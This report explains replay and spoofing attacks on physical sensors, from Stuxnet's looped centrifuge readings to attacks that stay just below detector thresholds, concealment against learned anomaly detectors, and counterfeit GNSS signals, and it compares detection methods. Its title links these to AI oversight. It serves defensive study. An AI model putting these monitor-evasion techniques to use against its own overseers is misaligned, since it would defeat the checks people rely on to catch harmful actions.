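# Replay and Spoofing Attacks on Physical Sensors: Which Detection Methods Held Up, and What They Suggest for AI Oversight

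## What replay and spoofing attacks are, and what it means for a detector to survive one

Spoofing and replay attacks make a sensor, or the people who rely on it, accept something false about the physical world. In a spoofing attack, the attacker supplies false signals that pass for genuine ones. In a replay attack, the attacker records or delays genuine data and presents them as live. Satellite navigation receivers, industrial plants, vehicles and surveillance cameras all face one or both kinds of attack. The best-documented replay attack on an industrial plant used Stuxnet, malware that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and was discovered in 2010.

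### Stuxnet: the attack and the view from the control room

At Natanz, thousands of gas centrifuges, grouped in cascades of 164, enriched uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas in fast, fragile rotors. Two versions of Stuxnet attacked the rotors in different ways, and popular accounts tend to merge the two attacks.

The earlier version raised the gas pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) and *Stuxnet 0.5* (McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues) both analyze its code and agree on the core of the mechanism. The malware sat inside an industrial controller, the small computer that reads a plant's sensors and drives its valves, between the electrical inputs and the plant's own control program. It waited until the plant had run steadily for long enough, which could take about 30 days. Then it stored 21 snapshots of the sensor inputs, one second apart, closed valves so that gas kept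 entering the centrifuges but could not leave, and fed the snapshots to the plant's program in a loop. That program kept running on the false inputs, but its commands to the valves no longer had an effect. Operators' screens would have shown a normal plant, and so would any automatic alarm that used the same values. The alarm's failure matters more for detector design, because it happened when the alarm and the operators relied on the same source.

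Each stage of a cascade had its own pressure controller, which would open a relief valve if the pressure rose too far. The loop did not reach these controllers because they had their own connections to the pressure sensors, so the attackers had to deceive them separately. Langner assumes, while admitting some uncertainty, that the attackers did this by corrupting the sensors' calibration so that any pressure registered as normal.

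The later version, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. By Langner's account, it drove them from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for fifteen minutes, and about a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and brought them back up over fifty minutes. The technical sources disagree about how the malware hid the change. The *Stuxnet Dossier*, written by Falliere, O Murchu and Chien for the security company Symantec, describes code that recorded the earlier operating frequencies and played them back to the monitoring software during the sabotage. Langner says the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet is that the speed attack used the recording loop. In his analysis, the malware suspended the plant's own program, so the speed values in the controller's memory stopped updating, and a display that read from that memory would have kept showing the last normal figure.

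The two accounts may conflict less than they appear to, since the *Dossier* places the playback in Windows software between the controller and the screen, while Langner is writing about the controller. On either account, any speed display would have looked normal. Langner could not establish that anyone at Natanz used the monitoring software in question to watch the drives.

Most people have heard a simpler version, which the journalist Kim Zetter gave to a committee of the US Congress. In *Fully Operational* (Zetter, 2025), the malware recorded normal operation for 30 days and then fed the recording to the engineers, and the speed attack worked in the same way after 26 days of recording. The code analyses instead support a wait of about 30 days followed by a recording of 21 seconds, and Langner confines the loop to the valve attack. The length of the recording matters because software can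 search for exact repetition. A 21-second loop repeats exactly, some 350 times in two hours, while a month of data would contain the plant's slow drifts and odd events.

The damage Stuxnet did is far less certain than how it worked. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the valve attack succeeded. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from international nuclear inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. They thought Stuxnet was a reasonable explanation but could not rule out badly made parts, and Langner also accepts that the plant's troubles in 2009 may have had another cause. The date fits the speed attack better than the valve attack. There is therefore no confirmed damage from the valve attack, which is the only undisputed case of replay in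 Stuxnet.

The plant's instruments did not expose Stuxnet either. A Belarusian antivirus company found the later version in 2010 because it behaved conspicuously on ordinary Windows computers. Langner does point to one physical signal that the attackers had left alone, the noise of the centrifuges. Experienced staff in the hall would have heard at least 164 centrifuges slow nearly to a halt and spin up again if they had taken off their ear protection.

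### Where a false reading enters

A series of steps connects a physical event to a person's belief about it, and an attacker can interfere at any step.

| Link | In the centrifuge hall | How an attack enters there |
|---|---|---|
| Physical event | Gas pressure rises | Sabotage changes the event itself; the deception comes further along |
| Sensor | A gauge turns pressure into an electrical signal | Spoofing from outside, such as counterfeit satellite signals at an antenna, or false calibration |
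| Transmission | The signal travels to the control program | Replayed or altered readings replace the live ones, as in the valve attack |
| Estimate | Software works out the state of the plant | The attacker alters or suspends the software, as in the speed attack |
| Human reader | An operator looks at a screen | False values go to the display, as in the *Dossier*'s account of the speed attack |

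Attacks on the estimate are older than Stuxnet. SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* describes malware, in use by 2005, that tampered with the results of high-precision calculation software, so it didn't need to fake sensor readings.

A check's position in this chain limits what it can catch. Encrypting the line between gauge and controller doesn't stop a counterfeit signal that enters at the gauge, and even careful analysis of the gauge's signal is useless if someone swaps the numbers afterwards. At Natanz, the alarms were downstream of where the false data entered, so they received only what the malware passed on.

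The term "concealment attack" describes an attack's purpose, which is to hide an abnormal physical state from a detector by altering sensor readings. Replay is one way to do this, as in the valve attack. Spoofing can have other purposes. When researchers led a yacht off course with counterfeit GPS signals, there was no abnormal state to hide at first, and the false position itself caused the deviation.

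### Residuals, thresholds and the cost of false alarms

Most automatic detectors in control engineering share one design, which Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, set out in general form. The detector keeps a running estimate of the plant's state. At each time step it moves the estimate forward using a model of the plant and the commands that the controller has just issued, and then corrects it partway towards the new reading. The difference between the measured value and the value the model predicted is the residual, *r*. In normal operation the residual hovers near zero, though never exactly at zero, because sensors are noisy and models are imperfect. The detector raises an alarm when

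|*r*| ≥ *d* + *m*

where *d* is the residual to expect in normal operation and *m* is a margin. The sum is the threshold. Engineers choose *m* so that the false-alarm rate, meaning how often the detector raises an alarm when there is no attack, stays below a limit they can live with.

Teixeira and colleagues put the detector next to the controller, where it receives only the incoming readings and outgoing commands, not the plant's true output. A small residual therefore shows that the readings agree with the model, but not that they just came from the plant. The correction step adds another weakness because it moves the estimate towards the readings, even when they are false.

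The limit on false alarms has to be much stricter than one might expect. Suppose a detector tests a sensor once a second and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of tests when nothing is wrong. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the detector raises about 86 false alarms a day, or one every 17 minutes. If the plant suffers one real attack in a year and the detector catches it at once, the true alarm will be one among about 31,500 false ones, and an operator who has learned to dismiss alarms will probably dismiss it too. Reducing false alarms to one a week would require an error rate of about 1.7 per million tests.

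Requiring two bad tests in a row before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. If errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm drops to about one in a million per test, or roughly one every twelve days. Real noise tends to come in bursts, so the actual reduction is smaller.

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate. Running the test for longer can ease this tradeoff. If a test has a 10% chance of catching an attack in any given second, and the seconds are independent, it will catch the attack within a minute with probability 1 − 0.9⁶⁰, or about 99.8%. But the seconds of a replay aren't independent. If a test judges each reading on its own and the 21 recorded seconds passed it when they were live, they will pass on every loop, so the detector is no more likely to catch the attack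 after 350 loops than after one.

Engineers can measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector on a healthy plant and counting the alarms, but the detection rate they measure depends on which attacks they try. A detector that catches 99% of a library of recorded attacks may do worse against attacks that aren't in the library, and an attacker can choose one of those.

### The attacker who knows the detector

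An adaptive attacker knows the detector and shapes the attack to avoid it. An attacker who can read a plant's design documents has different capabilities from one who can rewrite its sensor data. Teixeira and colleagues therefore describe an attacker by three things: prior knowledge of the plant, its controller and its detector; the channels the attacker can read; and the channels the attacker can change. A decade later, *A Survey on Cyber-Resilience Approaches for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) still classified attacks this way.

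An eavesdropper can read channels but not change them. Jamming a sensor requires neither knowledge of the system nor the ability to read its channels. Replay requires the ability to read and change channels but, in this scheme, no knowledge of the system, because the plant has already produced a convincing set of readings. In what control engineers call a covert attack, the most demanding case, the attacker knows the plant, controller and detector completely, can read and change every sensor and command channel, and subtracts the effects of the sabotage from the readings. No detector that relies only on those channels can catch it.

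Stuxnet inspired the replay attack model, but it doesn't sit at the replay point of this map. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a review of the research literature, explains that a replay attacker needs no model of the plant to make the readings look right, but must understand the plant well enough to choose an action that harms it. At Natanz the second requirement was harder to meet. Langner argues that the attackers must have tested their code on a working cascade filled with real uranium hexafluoride. Concealing the attack took less effort, and an attacker with cruder aims could do it without that testing or detailed knowledge of the plant.

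An attacker who knows the threshold can also stay just below it. Suppose a water-level detector predicts each second's reading from the one before and tolerates a gap of up to one millimetre. A false level that drifts by slightly less than that each second raises no alarm, and after an hour it is wrong by about 3.6 metres. The detector never catches this attacker, but it may still be worth having because it limits how fast a false reading can drift unnoticed. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly the tank can overflow and how soon somebody looks at it.

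In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues measured how much harm an undetected attacker could do at a given limit on false alarms. They chose this measure because physical damage comes in degrees, whereas a theft of data mostly either happens or doesn't. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems*, published by the US standards institute NIST, proposes comparing detectors by the same trade-off between undetected harm and false alarms.

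In the rest of this report, a method survives if it still detects the attack, or still limits the damage, when the attacker knows how the method works. Its false-alarm rate must also be one that operators could tolerate, because otherwise a detector that always raises an alarm would survive every attack. The attacker may know the method's design but not its secret keys, since a method can be secure even when its design is public. This result applies only to the channels that the attacker could read and change in the test, and the method may fail against an attacker with access to more.

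Five approaches have enough evidence behind them to judge in this way, and each assumes something different about what the attacker cannot do. Process models compare readings with the physics of the plant, assuming that false readings will eventually contradict it. Other detectors look for traces of forgery in the signal itself, such as an odd jump in power or a distorted waveform. Comparing different kinds of sensors works as long as the attacker cannot deceive all of them consistently; at Natanz, a worker's hearing would have counted as one of these sensors. With a secret challenge, the defender adds a small random disturbance to the system and checks that the measurements respond to it. An old recording would not respond. Digital signatures prove who produced a piece of data and that nobody has altered it, but they do not by themselves prove that the data are fresh, since a recording of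 a signed message also carries a valid signature.

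## Checking readings against a model of the physical process

When a valve above a tank opens, the water level rises at a rate that depends on the flow in, the flow out and the area of the tank's base. If an attacker reports a steady level while the valve is open, a computer that receives both the level and the valve's position can detect the contradiction with simple arithmetic.

Supporters of physics-based detection argue that an attacker can disguise malicious software or network traffic but can't change physical laws such as the conservation of mass. To stay hidden, the attacker has to invent readings that a real plant could have produced in response to its commands. Urbina and colleagues argue that this requirement reduces the harm, because an attacker whose false readings must stay close to plausible behavior has less room to push the plant into a dangerous state.

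The check also suits old equipment. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) points out that many industrial devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption. A physics-based detector needs only the readings and commands that the plant already sends to a central computer. It can also check sensors against each other where their measurements overlap. *No Need to Know Physics* (Erba and Tippenhauer, 2020) compares a plant to a street under camera surveillance, where an intruder can replay old footage, but the weather and daylight in it may not match what other sensors record.

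### From a prediction to an alarm

Many of these detectors get their predictions from a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines a model's forecast with noisy measurements. Tunga, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks*, describe the plant with two equations:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *F x*ₖ + *G u*ₖ + *v*ₖ

*y*ₖ = *C x*ₖ + *η*ₖ

Here *x* is the plant's true state at time step *k*, such as its levels and temperatures, *u* is the set of commands, and *y* is the set of readings. *F* describes how the state changes on its own, *G* how commands change it, and *C* how the readings depend on it. The terms *v* and *η* are random noise in the plant and the sensors, respectively.

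Nobody has direct access to *x*, so the filter keeps an estimate, *x̂*, and repeats three steps:

1. It predicts the next reading, *C x̂*.
2. It subtracts the prediction from the actual reading, which gives the residual *r* = *y* − *C x̂*.
3. It calculates the next estimate, *F x̂* + *G u* + *L r*, where the gain *L* determines how strongly the residual corrects the estimate.

Suppose the filter predicts a water level of 602 millimetres and the gauge shows 605. The residual is 3 millimetres. With a gain of 0.2, the filter adds 0.6 millimetres to its estimate, which becomes 602.6. If the pumps add 2 millimetres of water per second, it predicts 604.6 for the next second. Engineers calculate the gain from the two kinds of noise, so it is small when the gauge is noisy and large when the plant is unpredictable.

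Whether 3 millimetres is suspicious depends on how widely the residual normally scatters. For a single sensor, the chi-squared test divides the residual by its normal standard deviation and squares the result, so with a standard deviation of 2 millimetres the score is 2.25. For several sensors the score is

*z* = *r*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *r*

where Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each residual normally varies and how the residuals vary together. If two gauges usually err in the same direction, the test gives a high score when they err in opposite directions, even if both errors are small.

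If the noise is Gaussian and nobody is attacking, the score follows a chi-squared distribution whose average equals the number of sensors, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate. With three sensors, a threshold of 7.81 gives false alarms in 5% of tests, and a threshold of 16.27 gives them in 0.1%.

The chi-squared test judges each time step separately. A thousand scores in a row just below the threshold raise no alarm, although chance would almost never produce such a run. The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds memory by keeping a running total:

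*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + *z*ₖ − *b*)

The cumulative sum test raises an alarm when the running total *S* exceeds a threshold, then resets *S* to zero. Engineers set the bias *b* at or slightly above the normal average of *z*, so in ordinary operation the total keeps falling back towards zero. With a bias of 3, an alarm threshold of 20 and a false signal that scores 7 at every step, the total climbs by 4 each time and passes the threshold at the sixth step. A chi-squared test with a threshold of 7.81 would never raise an alarm for this signal, because each score is below the threshold.

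Tunga and colleagues calculated how far an attacker could push a plant under each test without triggering an alarm. The attacker can hold the chi-squared score at its threshold indefinitely, but can raise CUSUM's running total to its threshold only once, and after that the score can be no higher than the bias. The lasting deviation is proportional to the square root of the permitted score. In their example, a simulated chemical reactor with three sensors and a 5% false-alarm rate, the permitted score was 7.81 for chi-squared and 3 for CUSUM, so CUSUM reduced the deviation by about 38%. Allowing fewer false alarms increases CUSUM's advantage, because it raises the chi-squared threshold but not the bias. At one false alarm in a thousand tests, the same calculation gives a reduction of 57%.

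These bounds depend on two conditions. First, the plant must settle on its own after a disturbance, as this reactor does. A tank has no natural level to return to, so a small false signal can keep moving the level throughout the attack. Second, the attacker must avoid every alarm. Tunga and colleagues report that an attacker who raises alarms only as often as the detector's normal false-alarm rate can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless operators use additional checks.

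### Why a recording can pass

Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analyzed replay attacks against this kind of detector in 2009, the year before Stuxnet's discovery. In *TRUST Security Seminar*, Sinopoli says they assumed a linear plant with Gaussian noise, a standard optimal controller and a chi-squared detector. They also assumed that the plant is in steady state, so its readings fluctuate around constant values. The attacker doesn't know the plant's dynamics, only that operators expect the plant to stay steady.

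The filter's equations explain why this can work. During the replay, the filter receives the same readings as it did during the recording. Its estimate at the start is slightly different this time, and *d* stands for that difference. The controller calculates its commands from the estimate, as *u* = *K x̂*. Subtracting the first run of the filter from the second makes the readings cancel out, which leaves

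*d*ₖ₊₁ = (*F* + *GK* − *LC*) *d*ₖ

This equation does not include the plant's true state. If the matrix in brackets shrinks differences over time, *d* goes to zero and the residual approaches the recorded residual, which was normal. With a factor of 0.5 per step, the difference falls to less than a thousandth of its initial size after ten steps. From then on, the detector raises alarms at its ordinary false-alarm rate, regardless of what is happening in the plant.

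If the matrix makes differences grow, the residual sets off the alarm and the replay fails. With a factor of 1.1, an initial difference is more than a hundred times larger after 50 steps. A control system with this property can still run normally because live readings keep correcting the estimate, and a replay removes that correction. But choosing the gains for this purpose would also make the estimate diverge whenever a sensor froze. Kebriaei (2019) proposes a separate detector signal that makes the residual unstable under replay while the plant stays stable, though this reduces control performance somewhat. Mo and Sinopoli proposed adding a secret random signal, called a physical watermark, to the commands.

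Replay can also fail because the plant is no longer in the state the attacker recorded. If an operator raises the target level of a tank during the replay, the model predicts a rise and the recording shows none. Erba and Tippenhauer note that the beginning and end of a replay are also risky for the attacker, since the readings may jump between recorded and live values. Stuxnet's valve attack avoided much of this risk by waiting until the plant had run steadily for a long time.

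### Limiting the damage from attacks that raise no alarm

Other attackers calculate false readings, which is called false data injection. An early target was the power grid, where a control center estimates the state of the network from many meters and looks for meters that disagree with the rest. *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* credits Liu and colleagues with showing that calculated errors can get past this check. Suppose the honest readings are *Hx* plus noise, where *x* is the grid's state and *H* converts states to readings. Adding *Hc* produces the readings of a grid whose state is *x* + *c*, so the meters still agree with one another while the estimate is wrong by *c*. The attacker must know *H* and control every meter that the change affects, so protecting a few well-chosen meters can rule out many such attacks.

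In plants that change over time, it also matters how far small errors can add up. *False data injection attacks in control systems* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives an exact condition under which an attacker who controls some sensors can destabilize a plant without detection, and a design method for making the plant more resilient. *Integrity Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* characterizes the full set of states that an attacker could reach while evading a chi-squared detector.

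Urbina and colleagues assume a worst-case attacker who knows the model, the test and the threshold, and always stays below the threshold. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against this attacker, so the rate can't show which detector is better. Instead, they plot the largest deviation per unit of time that the attacker can cause without raising an alarm against the average time between false alarms. For each threshold, they count false alarms in data without attacks and work out the most harmful attack that the same threshold would miss. The better detector allows less deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

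An experiment on a room-sized water treatment plant shows why the choice of measure matters. The team tried to lower the water's pH below 5, which would damage the plant's filters. A simple linear model with CUSUM caught every attack they first tried, so by the usual standard they could have reported 100% detection. They then designed attacks to evade the detector. When the detector used a linear model, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes without an alarm. The best nonlinear model delayed this to more than five minutes, and no model prevented it indefinitely. The extra time helps only if a person or another safeguard intervenes during it.

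The results were better for a water tank, whose behavior a single equation describes well. The controller shut the inlet at 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1, so the attacker had to hide a rise of 0.3 metres. In attacks lasting 40 minutes on average, a test without memory let the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM prevented a spill with one false alarm every 170 minutes. Urbina and colleagues consider that rate tolerable, but it means more than eight false alarms a day per tank, and a plant may have many tanks. The estimate is also rough, since eight hours of normal operation would contain only about three such alarms.

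The team also recorded traffic from a large American water utility with more than 100 controllers. They couldn't attack a working utility, but they used its data to measure false alarms under realistic conditions, and CUSUM again did better than the test without memory. Modeling two closely related signals together limited the attacker more than modeling one alone, if the attacker controlled only one of them. Most detectors in the team's survey of earlier research used tests without memory.

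Researchers simulated a power grid to test attacks that would have damaged real equipment. In these attacks, the attacker manipulated the machinery, not the sensors. The largest undetected frequency deviation was about ten times smaller when the detection model used the controller's commands as well as past readings, rather than past readings alone. When the controller included an integral term, which adds up past errors and corrects for them, the manipulation had no lasting effect, although its temporary effect could still be large. False sensor readings had a lasting effect with or without the integral term.

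A process model with memory can limit the damage done by an attacker who knows how it works, if the model is accurate, the harm builds up slowly and some sensors or commands stay out of the attacker's reach. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge that it fails against a covert attacker, who controls every sensor and actuator. They also leave open what should happen after an alarm. A plant could ignore its sensors and run on the model's predictions for a while, but engineers would first have to make sure this was safe when the alarm was false.

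### Detectors that learn normal behavior

A tank needs one equation, but a water utility may have thousands of signals and nobody who can write down how they all interact. Researchers have therefore trained detectors on recordings of normal operation. Erba and colleagues tested one such design, which needs neither equations nor examples of attacks. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input as its output. After training on normal data, the network reproduces normal combinations of readings accurately and unusual ones badly, so the difference between input and output serves as the residual. The detector averages the squared differences over all sensors and several recent time steps, and raises an alarm when the average exceeds a threshold set from the training data.

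They tested the detector on two datasets. BATADAL, from an attack-detection competition, contains simulated data for 43 variables in a water distribution network, recorded every 15 minutes in this version. It covers a year of normal operation and 14 attacks. WADI comes from a physical water distribution testbed in Singapore, with readings from 82 sensors every second. It covers two weeks of normal operation and 15 attacks over two days. Recall, the share of time steps under attack that the detector flags, was 0.60 on BATADAL and 0.68 on WADI before anyone tried to hide the attacks. The detector also raised false alarms in about 1% of normal time steps, or about 14 minutes a day on the testbed.

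The team then compared three attackers. The first replayed readings from the same hour on an earlier day. The second knew the detector completely and searched for changes that would bring the averaged error below the threshold. The third knew only that the plant used a detector of this general type, and trained a neural network on normal readings to disguise abnormal ones.

When the attacker controlled every sensor, simple replay worked at least as well as the other methods and reduced recall to 0 on BATADAL and 0.07 on WADI. Replaying only some of the sensors often made the attack easier to detect, because the old readings contradicted the live ones. When the attacker controlled 25 of the 43 BATADAL variables, replay raised recall from 0.60 to 0.94.

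Replaying only a few sensors can lower a detector's recall. In Erba and colleagues' tests on WADI, replaying a well-chosen four of the 82 sensors lowered recall to 0.44 and replaying 70 lowered it to 0.55, although replaying between 15 and 60 raised it. On BATADAL, replaying only the sensors attached to one controller reduced recall to 0.36. Their conclusion that replay increases the number of alarms unless the attacker controls at least 95% of the readings is therefore a poor basis for deciding how many sensors to protect.

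Optimized concealment required changing far fewer sensors. The attacker who knew the detector's internals reduced recall on WADI from 0.68 to 0.12 by changing 4 of 82 readings. The averaging probably helps explain this, since correcting a few of the worst readings can bring the average for the whole plant below the threshold. The researchers had picked the sensors most useful for concealment, which favored the attacker. But recall was also 0.12 when they limited the attacker to a single controller's sensors, so the result doesn't depend entirely on that choice. The attacker who didn't know the detector's internals reduced recall to 0.27 with four sensors.

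Concealment also worked when the team repeated five manipulations live on the testbed. The detector caught four of them without concealment and none with it, although the attacker in this test could change all the readings. On BATADAL, the third attacker's disguises also worked against two detectors with different neural network designs. Erba and colleagues argue that training a detector on examples of disguised attacks, a common defense in other fields, doesn't apply here because these detectors learn only from normal data.

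Recall doesn't measure physical damage, so these results aren't directly comparable with those of Urbina and colleagues. Still, the attackers in these tests hid much of their sabotage without scaling it back to stay close to normal operation, which suggests that the detector did little to limit the harm.

### Detectors that miss impossible readings

Even the weakest of these attackers produced readings that looked physically plausible. Erba and Tippenhauer asked whether attackers needed plausible readings to avoid detection. They tested four detectors from leading security conferences, one by Urbina and colleagues and the others by groups whose first authors were Wissam Aoudi, Cheng Feng and Yuqi Chen. They used false readings that required no knowledge of the plant's physics. In one attack, every sensor under the attacker's control constantly reported its long-term average. Another attack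 used random noise with the sensor's usual average and spread, and a third replayed old data.

| Detector | What it checks | Recall without concealment | Recall with flat readings | Recall with replay of all its sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aoudi | How one sensor's readings develop over time | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Feng | Learned rules that link sensors and actuators | 0.47 | Below 0.01 | 0.01 |
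| Urbina and colleagues, single-sensor version | One sensor's next reading, predicted from its past, with CUSUM | 0.28 | 0 | Below 0.01 |
| Chen | Several sensors together, at two points in time | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Flat readings defeated three of the four detectors, even though a real sensor almost always shows some noise and a human operator would easily spot the flat line. Many of the rules in Feng's detector state what should happen after an event, such as a pump switching on. Constant readings contain no events, so those rules never apply and the detector finds no violation. An attacker could also reduce this detector's recall to about 0.01 by changing only 4 of the 43 variables.

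Chen's detector resisted both flat readings and noise. Its recall was 0.96 when the attacker replayed one of its three sensors, 0.77 with two, and zero with all three. Erba and Tippenhauer then removed parts of the detector to find out what made it robust. Without the comparison over time, flat readings set at each sensor's median value defeated it. When it tracked only one sensor over time, every attack succeeded. A version trained only on normal data was still robust, so the protection came from checking several sensors together and over time, not from examples of abnormal behavior.

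The results in the table warrant some caution. Erba and Tippenhauer had to rebuild two of the detectors from their published descriptions, and they couldn't reproduce Feng's original results on the original datasets. The version of Urbina's detector that they tested predicts one sensor from its own past and ignores the controller's commands. Urbina and colleagues had already found such models much weaker than models that include the commands, so its failure is weak evidence against their preferred design. Chen's detector used only three sensors in a simulated plant, which makes its perfect score less impressive. The finding that flat readings can pass is still damaging, because the public datasets did not adequately represent such attacks, so good scores on them had hidden the weakness.

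*Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed, 2026) describes an attack that does not require knowledge of the vehicle's physics. It caused a 2.51-metre lane departure in a vehicle model and a speed error of about 8 kilometres per hour on real-time test hardware, while evading five detection systems. The attacker needed unauthenticated messages, long recordings of normal driving, and conditions during the attack similar to those in the recordings. The stealth results cover only detectors that test the size of the residual.

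## Detecting counterfeit satellite navigation signals at the receiver

An attacker can reach a satellite navigation receiver by radio, without the access to controllers or a network needed to tamper with a plant's readings. GPS, Galileo and other global navigation satellite systems (GNSS) transmit from more than 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are weaker than thermal noise when they arrive, as Kriezis, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing Monitoring Using Low-Cost COTS Receivers*. Most civil signals also follow published formats without cryptographic protection, which makes them easy to imitate.

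### How travel times become a position

Each satellite broadcasts a repeating code, along with data about its orbit and clock. The receiver turns these signals into a position in four steps:

1. It generates its own copy of a satellite's code and shifts the copy in time until it best matches the incoming signal. The strength of the match, plotted against the shift, forms a triangle called the correlation peak.
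2. The location of the peak gives the signal's arrival time. Subtracting the transmission time gives the travel time, which is typically around 0.07 seconds.
3. Multiplying the travel time by the speed of light gives the distance to the satellite, about 21,000 kilometres in this case.
4. The receiver finds the place whose distances to all the satellites fit these measurements.

The receiver's cheap clock complicates the third step. If the clock is wrong by a millionth of a second, every distance comes out wrong by 300 metres. Engineers therefore call the measured distance a pseudorange. All the pseudoranges share the same clock error, so the receiver can treat the error as a fourth unknown, alongside its three coordinates, and solve for all four with at least four satellites. For satellite *i*,

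*ρ*ᵢ = |*s*ᵢ − *p*| + *c t* + *e*ᵢ

where *ρ* is the pseudorange, *s* the satellite's position, *p* the receiver's position, *c* the speed of light, *t* the clock offset and *e* the noise. The solution gives the receiver accurate time as well as a position, and mobile phone towers and power grids use GNSS mainly for the time. An attacker can falsify either one.

With five or more satellites, the receiver has more equations than unknowns, so it can check whether the measurements agree. This check is receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). The receiver finds the position and clock offset that best fit the measurements, then checks the residuals. If a faulty satellite clock makes one pseudorange 500 metres too long, no position and clock offset fit all the measurements, and the residuals grow.

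A careless attacker who falsifies one signal causes the same disagreement. A more careful attacker chooses a false position *p*′ and a false clock offset *t*′, and transmits signals with the pseudoranges that a receiver there would measure:

*ρ*ᵢ′ = |*s*ᵢ − *p*′| + *c t*′

The receiver then computes *p*′ and *t*′, and the residuals contain only noise, however far *p*′ is from the true position. Calculated errors in meter readings pass a power grid's check for the same reason.

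Meaconing, the replay of satellite navigation signals, produces a consistent set without any calculation. A simple meaconer receives the real signals at its own antenna and rebroadcasts them. The victim's receiver calculates the position of the meaconer's antenna and, because of the delay, a time slightly in the past.

### Differences and interactions

Mark Psiaki and Todd Humphreys had worked on both spoofers and defenses since 2008. In their 2016 survey, *GNSS Spoofing and Detection*, they argue that every detection method in a receiver looks for either a difference between the false and true signals that the receiver can measure, or an interaction between the two signals, which occurs because the true signal is still arriving at the same antenna.

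An attacker can avoid the interaction in two ways. One is to transmit so powerfully that the true signal no longer matters, but the high power is an obvious difference. The other is nulling, in which the attacker also transmits an inverted copy of the true signal to cancel it. This is difficult because the copy must match the true signal's strength and phase at the victim's antenna. The main civil GPS signal has a wavelength of 19 centimetres, so an error of about 10 centimetres in the path length makes the copy reinforce the true signal instead of cancelling it. Still, Humphreys's group found in experiments that it could overcome the calibration difficulties.

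This is why an attacker has trouble satisfying every check at once. Detection still isn't guaranteed, because a difference can be too small for a particular receiver to measure.

### What each check measures

The simplest check measures the total power arriving at the antenna. A false signal usually has to be somewhat stronger than the true one to take control of the receiver, so total power tends to rise when an attack begins. Psiaki and Humphreys treat a sudden rise of more than one or two decibels, or roughly 25% to 60%, as a possible sign of an attack. Most receivers can already track input power through their automatic gain control, which reduces amplification when the input gets stronger.

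Power alone can't distinguish spoofing from jamming, in which a transmitter drowns out the satellite signals with noise. Kriezis and colleagues therefore combine power with each satellite's signal-to-noise ratio. Jamming raises the power and lowers the ratio, while a building that blocks the sky lowers the ratio without raising the power. If the power rises and the ratio doesn't fall, spoofing is the likely explanation. The ratio alone is also unreliable because a spoofer can add noise to keep it normal, but that noise raises the total power. The combination works less well when the false signals are only slightly stronger than the true ones, and the attacker may be able to reduce the power after taking control.

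A distortion check is most useful against these weaker attacks. When the false and true signals have similar strength and nearly the same timing, their correlation peaks overlap and the sum is no longer a clean triangle. A receiver can detect the change by measuring the correlation at additional time shifts around the peak. Reflections from buildings and water also distort the peak by adding delayed copies of the signal. The detector has to rule out reflections before it raises an alarm, so it may miss an attack that resembles one.

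A very strong false signal causes little distortion, because the true peak is tiny beside it. The peaks also overlap only temporarily. Each element of the basic civil GPS code lasts about a microsecond, during which light travels 300 metres, so the peaks separate once the false pseudorange is wrong by a few hundred metres. The receiver can then search all possible time shifts for a second signal from the same satellite, but this takes much more computation and fails if the attacker has drowned out or cancelled the true signal.

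Drift checks compare changes in the calculated time and position with what the clock and the vehicle can physically do. If a clock's rate is uncertain by one part in a billion, an attacker can shift the time by a nanosecond every second without exceeding that uncertainty. After an hour the time is wrong by 3.6 microseconds, equivalent to about 1.1 kilometres of range. A better clock reduces how far an attacker can shift the time undetected. Inertial sensors, or limits on how fast the vehicle can move and turn, do the same for position.

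Drift checks have an additional advantage against meaconing. A replayed signal always arrives late, because the attacker must receive it before rebroadcasting it. When the receiver switches to the replayed signal, the delay must appear as a jump in time, position or both. *Trends and Challenges in Next-Generation GNSS Interference Management* (2025) shows a similar effect under spoofing, with a receiver's time and position jumping simultaneously. The example comes from the 2024 edition of Jammertest, an annual event in Norway where organizers broadcast real interference for researchers to study. A receiver that knows the time precisely can detect a much shorter delay than one with a poor clock.

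The fourth check measures the direction from which each signal arrives. Real satellites are spread across the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction. If a receiver has two antennas, a signal from one side reaches the nearer antenna first, and the receiver can measure the delay as a difference in the phase of the radio wave. Psiaki and Humphreys estimate that a good receiver measures phase to about a fortieth of a cycle. For the main GPS signal, that is about 5 millimetres, which is enough to find a direction to within about three degrees with antennas 10 centimetres apart. Two antennas give one component of the direction, and three or more can give the full direction.

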